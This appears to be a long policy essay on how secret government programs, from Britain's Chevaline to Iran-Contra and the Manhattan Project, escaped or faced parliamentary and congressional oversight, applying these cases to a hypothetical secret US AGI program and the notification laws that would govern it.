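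In July 1974, ministers saw an estimate of about £170 million over ten years. By 1977 the figure had risen to £810 million, partly through inflation. Wilson's successor, James Callaghan, and a small group of ministers decided to carry on. Parliament voted the money without being able to see what it was for. The Defence Secretary, Francis Pym, later explained in Hansard (1980), the official record of debates, that the cost fell under several headings of the defense budget and that, for security reasons, the government did not identify nuclear spending separately.

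Labour governed with a tiny majority or none for most of this period, and many of its own members opposed nuclear weapons. In March 1979 the Commons brought down Callaghan's government by a single vote, after a dispute about Scottish self-government. Members were willing to dismiss a government, but most of them knew too little about Chevaline to consider doing so over that program.

Pym told the Commons the code name and the cost, about £1,000 million, on 24 January 1980. He said in the same speech that development was close to completion (Hansard, 1980), so members could no longer save much of the money by objecting. The debate was the first in the Commons on nuclear weapons in 15 years, and it took place on a procedural motion to adjourn. The government still claimed later that the House had backed its policy by 308 votes to 52, a claim one member disputed in August (Hansard, 1980).

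Replying for Labour, William Rodgers complained that people often had to go to Washington to find out what was happening in Whitehall. He had himself been a defense minister in the mid-1970s, in the government that hid Chevaline. Two years later, a Labour peer protested in the House of Lords that ministers had concealed the decision from both Houses. Hansard (1982) shows that the Conservative minister replied that Labour had taken the main funding decisions, and that he could not say when Parliament had first heard of the project.

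A newly elected government may not expose its predecessor's secret programs. Labour could have exposed Chevaline in 1974 but continued it instead. The Conservatives revealed it when the system nearly worked and they were preparing the public case for a successor to Polaris. A party that inherits a secret program may want to use it, and once it does, it shares the blame. The same could happen with an AGI program, which an incoming president might find even harder to give up.

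Some of those involved doubted that so much secrecy was necessary. Stoddart and Baylis write that four governments kept the project secret even from many of their own Cabinet members. Sir John Nott recalled at a 2007 British Academy discussion that Margaret Thatcher gave her Cabinet about 30 seconds on the 1980 decision to buy Trident, the successor system. After becoming Defence Secretary, he insisted on a full briefing in 1982 when the government chose an upgraded version. He thought the earlier secrecy was completely unnecessary and that even a leak would have strengthened deterrence.

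### How much do voters mind?

Earlier disclosure would restrain leaders only if voters punished what they learned. In *Why So Secretive?* (2020), Rachel Myrick tested whether Americans object to secrecy itself. Polls had long shown little support for covert action, but people might dislike it because they expect it to fail or to involve dirty methods. Myrick isolated the effect of secrecy by keeping the operation the same and changing only what the government told the public.

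She ran three survey experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults whose makeup matched the population's. Participants read about a foreign dictator or a civil war in which the United States intervened. In some versions the government informed the public, and in others it kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated the government's actions from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval), then rated them again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

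| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before the outcome was known | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard version | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. Some participants told that over 80% of the public opposed interference | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy gave no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Secrecy lowered the government's rating by more than half a point on the seven-point scale at first, but by much less once people knew the result. Success mattered between 2.5 and 6.5 times as much as secrecy. In the first experiment, a secret operation that succeeded averaged about 4.2, and an open one that failed averaged about 3.2. Secrecy did not lower ratings significantly more when the government acted against public opinion. When Myrick repeated the first experiment with a fourth sample and asked for a single rating at the end, secrecy mattered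 even less.

Participants disliked secrecy most when it had no military purpose. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, similarly found that people were less tolerant of secret talks when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. A president who hid an AI program from domestic opponents might therefore lose more public support than one who hid it from China, though he would probably tell voters that China was the reason.

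These experiments measured approval of imaginary operations abroad, not choices between candidates. They don't show how people would react to a government that used AI against its own citizens, which might anger them far more than a secret war. Participants also received a plain account of what had happened, while real voters learn from officials and reporters, who may disclose selectively. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), another study based on survey experiments, concludes that anonymous official comments can raise support for military force because people take them as a sign that the policy is working.

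Party loyalty would probably weaken the reaction further. Myrick cites research by Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner that found partisanship and policy views largely override Americans' constitutional objections to presidents acting alone. She expects people to condemn secrecy in the other party's president and excuse it in their own. The divided polls of 2006 fit that expectation.

Economic growth in an election year predicts presidential results much better than growth earlier in the term. Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz studied why in *Substituting the End for the Whole* (2014), using surveys and experiments in which people judged presidents' economic records. They found that voters intend to judge the whole term but substitute the final year without meaning to, because the total is hard to find or work out. Participants who were given the cumulative growth figure no longer put extra weight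 on the election year.

If voters judge other conduct as they judge economic growth, a leader who expects a secret to come out would prefer that to happen early in his term. Disclosure would then restrain him most in the final weeks before an election, which is also when, under Keller's fairness argument, an editor would be most reluctant to publish. A secret abuse is different from slow growth, however, and a shocking one may stay in people's minds for years.

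### What late disclosure can still achieve

Disclosure can change law and end careers even when it comes too late for voters to act on it. The best American example is the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church of Idaho in 1975–76. The Senate set it up after Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States. The committee showed that the CIA had opened Americans' mail for about twenty years and that the NSA had obtained copies of international telegrams for three decades. It also documented the FBI's campaign to disrupt lawful political groups. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself.

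The revelations had lasting effects. President Ford banned political assassination in 1976, after the committee investigated CIA plots against foreign leaders. Both chambers of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 Congress passed the surveillance law that Bush's program later bypassed. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, lost his job within days of Hersh's article. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, pleaded no contest in 1977 to charges that he had failed to testify fully to the Senate about operations in Chile.

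Voters contributed little to this directly. The presidents in office during most of the abuses were dead by then, and Nixon had already resigned. Congress, journalists and prosecutors imposed the consequences, some of which fell on unelected officials. The prospect of such consequences still gives officials some reason to behave. An intelligence chief who expects to be subpoenaed after he retires may refuse an order, even if the president faces no electoral risk in giving it.

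The 1978 law did not stop Bush from authorizing warrantless surveillance in 2001, but it gave Comey and his colleagues a legal standard to apply, and it meant the program was possibly illegal when the Times revealed it in December 2005. The surveillance was still running then, so Congress and the courts could change what happened next, whereas they could do nothing about bombs that had already fallen on Cambodia. Late disclosure of an AGI program would help most if officials were still using it in ways that others could stop and Congress still had the power to stop them.

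### The cases nobody knows about

Historians can study these programs only because somebody revealed them. The table omits programs that remain secret, whose lags are longer and possibly permanent, so the typical lag looks shorter than it is. It also omits the most successful deceptions, including any that helped a leader win an election.

The selection also hides evidence in favor of elections. If a president rejects a plan because he fears voters will find out, there may be no program to expose, so electoral deterrence could have prevented many abuses without leaving a trace. Myrick mentions research suggesting that the US government avoids covert operations in countries with dense communications networks, where exposure is more likely. This is some evidence that leaders take the risk of exposure seriously, although it concerns backlash abroad as well as at home.

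The table also leaves out secrets that came out quickly. In the Iran-Contra affair, for example, a Lebanese magazine exposed the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran about fifteen months after they began. Three programs that outlasted elections cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that it has happened in two democracies with a free press and competitive elections.

How the secrets came out may tell us more about AGI than the average lag would. Falsifying the Cambodia records required the help of people such as Major Hal Knight, who had no stake in Nixon's policy and eventually talked. The surveillance program involved telephone companies and government lawyers, some of whom thought it illegal. An AGI project might have only the small core team that Aschenbrenner expects, and even fewer people could know how officials use the finished systems. Reporters would then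 have far fewer potential sources.

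## Who in Congress would be told, and what could they do with the knowledge?

Officials have a legal duty to tell Congress about many of the activities they keep secret from the public, but they rarely have to tell all 535 members. Several laws cover different secret activities, depending on who runs them and what they are for, and each law requires officials to inform a different group. None of these laws mentions AGI, so who learned about a secret AGI program would depend on which agency ran it and how officials used it.

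### What officials must report

The broadest duty to inform Congress covers intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant ones they plan. Agencies must do this with due regard for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters, which gives them room to argue for telling less. But the Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* give them no authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. The committees have no veto, because the Code lets officials start an activity without their approval.

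Stricter rules apply to covert action, which means trying to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. The president must first sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* normally requires him to report the finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins. In an emergency he can decide first but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. Agencies may not spend money on a covert action without a finding, and no finding can authorize a breach of the Constitution or a statute.

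In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president can report a finding to only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give them written reasons for the restriction, and must tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both full committees or send the eight a new statement of reasons, and can keep renewing the restriction this way. A six-month wait may be tolerable in a long covert operation, but AI systems could advance several generations in that time during the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner expects.

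The president can also delay all notice, provided he informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay, but the law doesn't set a number of days. The Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises Congress, describes a case that illustrates the risk. In 1986 the director of the CIA, William Casey, agreed to notify the Senate Intelligence Committee before a continuing operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time. Several months earlier, President Reagan had reportedly signed a finding that authorized secret missile transfers to Iran. The committee learned of the finding only when the Iran-Contra affair became public that November.

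Secret military programs follow a different route. The Pentagon runs its most sensitive projects as special access programs, which restrict access more tightly than ordinary classified work. Under the U.S. Code, it must notify the armed services and appropriations committees, then wait 30 days before starting one. If the Secretary of Defense decides that including certain details in later reports would harm national security, he can limit those details to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and its defense subcommittee, at most 12 people. Officials call programs handled this way "waived". According to a note in the Code, the requirement for annual reports on special access programs ended in December 2021. The 30-day notice is still required, but it covers only a program's start.

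Intelligence agencies have their own version of special access programs, called controlled access programs. They must notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and the party leaders before creating one, and the Director of National Intelligence must brief those committees and leaders at least twice a year, according to the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*. The agency that builds nuclear weapons must also give 30 days' notice of a new special access program, but the U.S. Code lets its head waive that notice and tell only the committees' chairs and senior minority members.

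The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, enacted in 2022, covers similarly protected programs elsewhere in the government, including those the president orders. The office in charge must notify the four party leaders 30 days before starting such a program and brief them before spending any money. This rule is the most likely to cover a secret program inside the White House, but it does not entitle the intelligence and armed services committees to be told about it.

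The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is mainly about what to keep secret. Information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data as soon as it exists, even if no official has classified it. If an AI system produced a new warhead design, the design would be secret immediately, but a system capable of producing one would not necessarily be Restricted Data. The Act also requires the Energy Department to keep its congressional oversight committees informed, but producing Restricted Data does not in itself require notice to Congress.

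### Three uses of one system

Suppose the Pentagon has a secret AGI program and notified the defense committees when the program began. Officials then use the system to attack a foreign laboratory's computers, design weapons, and advise the White House on how to win votes in Congress.

| Use | How officials run it | Who must hear about it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cyber operation | Covert action | Intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Normally before it starts |
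| Foreign cyber operation | Military operation | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterwards, if it meets the legal definition of "sensitive" |
| Foreign cyber operation | Espionage | Intelligence committees | No fixed deadline |
| Weapons research | New Pentagon special access program | Defense committees | 30 days before the program starts |
| Weapons research | New program at the nuclear weapons agency | Defense committees, or only their chairs and senior minority members | 30 days before, unless waived |
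| Political analysis | New White House program | Four party leaders | 30 days before the program starts |
| Political analysis | New use of the existing system | No clear rule | No clear rule |

The attack on the laboratory could fall under any of three sets of rules, depending on how executive officials classify it. The covert action rules apply to cyber capabilities used in a covert action (Congressional Research Service, 2019). They exclude traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress put secret military cyber operations in that category. They also exclude operations whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, such as copying the laboratory's research. The classification determines whether legislators hear about an operation before or after it happens.

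The rules on weapons research cover programs better than uses. If researchers moved the system from missile guidance to autonomous drones, the Pentagon might not have to notify the committees again unless it set up another special access program. The covert action law is stronger here because the president must report significant changes to an operation he has already reported. The committees can still ask about new uses, but members have to know what to ask about. The U.S. Code bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' existing access to classified programs.

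Political analysis is the hardest case. The covert action law bans operations intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. But it defines covert action as something that influences conditions abroad, so it is doubtful whether the ban covers a purely domestic project. If White House staff only sent questions to the Pentagon's system, they could argue that they had created no new program for the 2022 law to cover. An intelligence agency must usually notify Congress before transferring a capability out of a controlled access program, but it might say that it had transferred only the system's answers.

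Much of this analysis would be legal. Every White House tries to predict how senators will vote, and doing it more accurately is not an abuse. If officials gave the system senators' private messages, they would probably break surveillance law. The president would have to ensure that the intelligence committees were told promptly about any illegal intelligence activity, so he would be reporting himself. But he could deny that the work was illegal or that it counted as intelligence.

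### What Congress has asked about AGI

Congress addressed AGI in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The provision, reproduced in the AGORA collection of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior Pentagon officials by 1 April 2026 to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must forecast progress, study adversaries' efforts and propose guardrails against misuse. Its report to the congressional defense committees is due by 31 January 2027. The report must have a public version and may include a classified annex.

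The section expires at the end of 2027. It does not define AGI or require anyone to tell Congress if the Pentagon begins building or using it. Officials could describe an existing program in the annex, but the section calls for forecasts and policy. Pentagon officials would also judge their own department's guardrails.

Congress had not passed the fiscal 2027 defense bill by mid-November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House approved its version 216 to 212, while the Senate failed to take up its own. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress finishes before then. If they lapse, the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would start again. The House bill includes a program for tracking AI incidents across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

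In *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), the veterans' group With Honor suggested two additions on AGI. The Pentagon's annual report on China would assess progress towards AGI, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer would address threats from AGI. Neither addition would require officials to report an American AGI program to Congress. A House Intelligence Committee bill comes closer to addressing concealment by forbidding agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. The bill would also fund more use of frontier AI in intelligence collection and cyber operations.

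Legislators would probably notice the cost of a large program. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration's latest request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. But neither a budget line for computers nor their electricity use would reveal what officials did with them.

### Senators who knew

In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a secret briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. That day he wrote a letter by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. He released the letter in December 2005, after the New York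 Times had exposed the program, and complained that nobody had addressed his concerns.

The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, accused Rockefeller of feigning helplessness. Rockefeller could also have demanded more briefings, or delayed a bill or a nomination without saying why. But his party was in the minority, and he would have been risking his influence over a legal and technical question that he was not allowed to discuss with an expert. Judging an AGI program without expert help would be even harder. A senator who heard that a system had passed its safety tests would need an engineer to tell her whether the tests were any good.

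As a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, but he could not tell the public. In 2011 he warned that people would be stunned when they learned how the government interpreted the Patriot Act. At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "not wittingly".

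Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question the day before and gave him a chance to correct his answer afterwards, but he did not change it. Wyden knew the answer was false but could not say so publicly without revealing the program. That June, documents leaked by Edward Snowden exposed the bulk collection of telephone records. Clapper called his answer "clearly erroneous" and said he had been thinking of a different program. Prosecutors never charged him. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, so Wyden's colleagues were willing to act once the public knew what he had known for years.

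The Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry into CIA detention shows what legislators can do with staff, documents and time. The CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons from 2002 and tortured some of them. It told the committee's leaders about its harsh interrogation methods in September 2002, after it had begun using them. Most committee members learned about the methods four years later, on the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the program. In 2003 Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged the CIA in a letter not to destroy recordings of interrogations, but the agency destroyed them in 2005.

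The Senate committee opened its full inquiry in March 2009, two months after President Obama had ended the program. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records in a building the agency leased, on computers it provided. In a final report of more than 6,700 pages, the committee concluded that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about how well the methods worked. The CIA disputed much of this, and several Republican members objected that the staff had not interviewed the officials involved.

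CIA employees also searched the part of the computer network set aside for the committee to learn how its staff had obtained an internal CIA review that supported some of the committee's findings. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, made the search public in March 2014, and the CIA's director, John Brennan, denied her account. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. A review board he appointed recommended no punishment.

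In December 2014 the committee published a redacted summary of about 525 pages. The full report is roughly twelve times as long and remains classified. The inquiry gave the public a detailed account, and Congress restricted interrogation methods by law the next year. But the program had ended before the inquiry began, so the inquiry could not have stopped it.

### Revealing a secret in Congress

A member of Congress can reveal a classified program during official proceedings without facing prosecution. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that members shall not "be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in Congress. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska used this protection to read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings. The Supreme Court held the next year that the clause protected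 him and his aide from questioning about the meeting, but not about their arrangements with a private publisher.

Wyden could therefore have described the telephone program on the Senate floor. Members rarely do this because their own chamber can still punish them, including by expelling them with a two-thirds vote. House members sign an oath of secrecy before they see classified information. A member who breaks the rules can also lose access to secrets. The House Armed Services Committee closed its classified files to Michael Harrington of Massachusetts in 1975, after he shared secret testimony about CIA operations in Chile.

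Many members also think that revealing a secret program would be wrong. A senator who reveals one usually can't be sure that she understands all of it, and she may endanger people she has never heard of. If every member who disliked a program revealed it, officials would have good reason to tell Congress less. These are strong reasons not to reveal a program over an ordinary policy dispute. They would be much weaker if a president were using an AGI program against his opponents. But a senator would have to be confident of her facts before revealing it, and eight busy leaders with no technical staff may never be that confident.

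Under a formal Senate procedure, the intelligence committee can vote to disclose secrets, and the full Senate can decide if the president objects. The Senate is not known to have used this procedure to overrule a president. In 2018 the House intelligence committee used a similar rule to publish a memo by its chairman, Devin Nunes, criticizing the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump approved the release, so the case does not show that the rule would work against a president who wanted to keep the information secret.

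### Who has a reason to look?

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compare two ways for Congress to watch the executive. In "police patrols," legislators inspect a sample of agencies' work for violations. With "fire alarms," they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups notice problems and complain, then step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that members sensibly prefer fire alarms because fire alarms let them spend less time on agencies that are behaving well and take credit for helping the people who complained.

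Few outsiders would be able to raise an alarm about a secret AGI program. A farmer knows when the government has cut her subsidy, but a senator whose messages an AI system has read may never find out. Congress would have to rely on patrols, in which members look for problems themselves, and these offer members less reward. In *Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2010), Amy Zegart and Julie Quinn compared intelligence with other policy areas and found fewer organized interest groups to raise alarms and less oversight activity in Congress. A member who spends years learning how spy agencies work can't tell voters much about what she achieved, and her district probably gains little from it.

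AGI might differ in one respect, because voters already care about AI. A member could win support by promising to monitor a government project. She would find it harder to prove she had kept that promise, and anxious voters might reward her more for a dramatic hearing than for months of reading classified test results.

Congress does inspect some secret programs regularly. From about 2010, staff of the intelligence committees visited the CIA each month to review videos of drone strikes. One senior aide told the Los Angeles Times in 2012 that he was not an imagery analyst and could only check whether the agency's description seemed to match what he saw. Unlike Rockefeller, he had regular access to the evidence, but he still had to trust the agency's experts.

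In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor who worked on national security law in the Biden White House, explains why AI makes security agencies harder to oversee. Outsiders can't see into the agencies, and people often can't see how an AI system reaches its conclusions. When an agency uses such a system in secret, overseers face both problems. They need to judge whether officials acted lawfully and competently and can justify their actions, but the officials may not know why the system recommended those actions.

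Suppose an AI system identifies a member of a senator's staff as a foreign agent. An honest official could tell the intelligence committee how often the system had been right in tests, but perhaps not why it had chosen this person. In that case, the committee could not distinguish a good inference from a political bias in the instructions. Records of what users asked the system would help, since a biased question can be easier to recognize than a flaw in the model. The committee would still need someone who could read the records and confirm they were complete.

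### The case for telling a few people

Some secrets deserve strict protection. If a foreign laboratory learned that an AI system had found a flaw in its network, the laboratory would repair it. Each additional person who knows a secret is also another target for spies. Members of Congress can keep such secrets. The CIA told some of them about Osama bin Laden's suspected hideout months before US forces killed him there in May 2011, and the news did not leak. A president may also tell eight members he trusts things that he would withhold from two full committees.

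Briefing only a few members of Congress can also change what the government does. TIME reported in 2004 that Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, objected strongly to a secret plan to help candidates Washington favored in Iraq's coming election, and that the administration scaled it back. She didn't need a vote, a public hearing or a technical adviser to see what was wrong with interfering in an election that the United States was publicly promoting as free, and the White House knew how bad exposure would look. A leader who learned that a president was using AGI against his opponents might be able to object just as effectively, provided the briefing described it as plainly.

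Even this example is disputed. Seymour Hersh reported in the New Yorker in 2005 that part of the Iraqi effort went ahead outside the normal channels, with retired intelligence officers and money that Congress had not necessarily approved. The administration denied intervening covertly in the election. If Hersh was right, Pelosi could not have known that the operation she had objected to was continuing.

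The need for secrecy also doesn't justify leaving leaders without expert help. If each member of the Gang of Eight could bring one cleared engineer and one cleared lawyer, 16 more people would know the secret, on top of the project's few hundred researchers. The eight could then ask better questions. This would add some risk of a leak, but much less than informing all of Congress.

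## Has Congress ever controlled or stopped a secret program?

A legislator who learns about a secret program still needs some power over it. Congress funded the atomic bomb without knowing what the money was for, then supervised nuclear weapons for thirty years through a single committee. In the winter of 1975–76, Congress ended a covert operation in Angola. In the 1980s, it banned support for another in Nicaragua, but White House staff kept that operation going with money from foreign governments, private donors and secret arms sales.

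### Paying for the atomic bomb

On 28 December 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for making bomb material, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Atomic Archive puts the project's total spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion. The War Department had to get Congress to appropriate that money without explaining why it was needed.

Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, described in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) how the project was funded. The money came from the Army Corps of Engineers' funds and from an account he supervised called "Expediting Production". When the department needed more, officials told a House appropriations subcommittee in closed session that the large sums were for a secret project.

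Senator Harry Truman came close to exposing the project. He chaired a committee on war contracts, which the Senate had created in 1941. In June 1943, his staff asked about a plant being built near Pasco, Washington, to make plutonium. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Truman by telephone that the plant was part of a very important secret development, and Truman agreed at once to drop the inquiry. Patterson recalled that the committee had at one point decided to visit Pasco, and that the War Department refused to allow it. By July 1943, Truman had heard a fairly accurate rumor about a secret explosive, but officials explained the weapon to him only after he became president in April 1945.

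Stimson briefed the Speaker, Sam Rayburn, and the two House party leaders on the Manhattan Project in February 1944, fourteen months after Roosevelt approved it. He briefed several senior senators that June. The leaders agreed to help get the money through. Congress authorized $800 million that year in an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

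By early 1945, other members were losing patience. The project employed 120,000 people, and constituents had told their representatives about waste and expensive housing. In February, officials asked a House subcommittee to let them transfer more money to the project. The officials said it had already cost $1.2 billion and refused to answer several other questions, but the subcommittee did not object.

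Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee for military appropriations, was less accommodating. Patterson had talked him out of visiting the project a year earlier. Now Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more, and the House was due to debate the transfer within days. Two Republican colleagues urged Patterson to show him a rough list of costs. Patterson, who had told all three that he did not know the nature of the project himself, recommended showing Engel the list, which would cover land, housing, roads and similar items. He thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested letting congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives of outstanding discretion to tour the main plants. Engel and four colleagues visited the Tennessee plant that May.

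Engel's power over money forced officials to negotiate with him, but he used it to ask about waste. The War Department could answer most of his questions without telling him that it was building a bomb, and Congress had no part in the decision to use one in August 1945. Congress might not have stopped the bomb even if it had known, since most members wanted to win the war and several seem to have preferred not to ask.

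### A committee with a right to know

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission to run the nuclear program and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later used in its intelligence laws. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work.

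The committee could act on what it learned. It handled nuclear legislation for both chambers, whereas most joint committees can only study a subject and report. It could issue subpoenas and hire its own experts, and by the mid-1960s the commission needed legislation from the committee every year before Congress could fund the commission. *Government of the Atom* (1963), by Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, calls it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

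The best-known success of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concerned the custody of nuclear weapons. In late 1960, members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found allied fighter aircraft standing ready with American nuclear bombs on board, guarded by a lone American soldier with a rifle. The committee warned the incoming president, John F. Kennedy, that the United States had too little control over these weapons. Weapons scientists were already working on electronic locks that would stop anyone from using a bomb without a code, and the committee pressed for them. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered them installed on American weapons in NATO.

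That case is the strongest evidence that Congress can improve a secret program while it is running. The members could inspect the weapons in person with an expert, and they had enough influence for a president to take their warning seriously. Some had also studied the subject for years. Chet Holifield of California, who led the tour, served on the committee from its creation until he retired in 1974. Senator Rockefeller had none of these advantages in 2003, when he could not consult even his own staff about the NSA program.

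But the committee was also one of the nuclear program's keenest supporters. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which the commission's scientific advisers opposed. Truman sided with McMahon. The committee also sponsored the 1957 law that limited what companies would have to pay after an accident at a civilian reactor. By the early 1970s, critics accused the committee and the commission of neglecting reactor safety because they wanted the industry to grow. Congress split up the commission in 1974, partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and abolished the committee in 1977.

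Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had good reasons to become promoters of the nuclear program. Several represented states with large nuclear sites, such as New Mexico and Washington, and the committee's importance grew with the program. Secrecy also kept most other members of Congress from challenging the committee's judgment. A joint committee on AGI might become just as loyal to its program, especially if its members came from states with large data centers and believed that the country was in a race with China. It might be very good at finding an unguarded system but never ask whether the project should slow down. The nuclear committee's defenders could answer that most of Congress also wanted more weapons and reactors, so a more skeptical committee would have been less representative.

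### Two covert wars and two bans

In 1975 the CIA secretly armed two factions in Angola's civil war. Some members of Congress learned of the operation in classified briefings, but it continued. The New York Times reported its scale on 13 December, and six days later the Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off the money. The House agreed in January by 323 to 99. President Gerald Ford denounced the ban but signed it, because Congress had attached it to that year's defense budget. Both votes exceeded two-thirds, so a veto would probably have failed anyway.

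From 1981 the CIA supported the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Representative Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, wrote a series of restrictions into spending laws. In December 1982 Congress barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. The administration continued its support, saying that it only wanted to stop arms shipments to rebels in El Salvador. A year later, Congress capped spending on the Contras at $24 million. In October 1984, after learning that the CIA had helped mine Nicaraguan harbors, Congress barred any agency "involved in intelligence activities" from directly or indirectly supporting the Contras' military operations.

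By then, staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, had started raising money elsewhere. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, obtained contributions from Saudi Arabia. Oliver North, a Marine officer on his staff, worked with former officials and arms dealers to supply the Contras. Administration lawyers later argued that the ban did not cover the council because it was not an intelligence agency. The congressional committees that investigated the affair reported in 1987 that $34 million had come from foreign countries, $2.7 million from private contributors, and $3.8 million from the profits of secret arms sales to Iran. The total, about $40 million, was more than the $24 million Congress had allowed before the ban.

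Members of Congress asked about press reports of North's activities. McFarlane assured them in writing in 1985 that his staff was obeying the law. In August 1986 North told members of the House Intelligence Committee in person that he was not raising money or giving military advice. He later admitted this was untrue.

An accident helped expose the operation. On 5 October 1986, Sandinista soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying arms and captured an American crewman, Eugene Hasenfus. The administration denied any connection with the flight. On 3 November a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran, and the next day Americans voted in the midterm elections. Democrats won control of the Senate, but voters did not learn that the arms sales had helped pay for the war until the attorney general, Edwin Meese, announced it three weeks later. Voters had also re-elected President Ronald Reagan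 in November 1984 without knowing about the Saudi money.

Congress then held about 40 days of public hearings. Lawrence Walsh, a court-appointed independent counsel, charged 14 people, and 11 pleaded guilty or were convicted. North and his superior, John Poindexter, were among those convicted, but lawmakers had promised not to use their testimony to Congress against them. Appeals judges overturned both men's convictions because trial witnesses might have drawn on that testimony. Prosecutors had to drop the case against Joseph Fernandez, a CIA station chief, when the government refused to release classified information he needed for his defense. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six officials, including former Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had not yet stood trial.

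Congress did not impeach Reagan, who denied knowing about the diversion of money from the arms sales. The Republican minority on the investigating committees called the affair a set of mistakes and argued that Congress had intruded on the president's control of foreign policy. The complaint that the law was unclear had some merit, since Congress had changed its mind almost every year and approved $100 million for the Contras in October 1986. A clearer ban would have weakened North's defense. But he also lied when Congress asked him directly, which a clearer ban would not have prevented.

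The Angola ban worked because the press had exposed the operation and the rebels' backers needed public money. The Boland Amendment cut off public money, but officials found other funding, which Congress discovered by chance.

### What Congress can do over a president's objection

Before 1983, Congress often gave the executive a power but kept the right to block particular uses of it by a vote of one or both chambers, an arrangement called the legislative veto. The Supreme Court ended it in *INS v. Chadha*. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States after he overstayed a student visa, and the House had voted to deport him under a law that allowed either chamber to reverse such decisions. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

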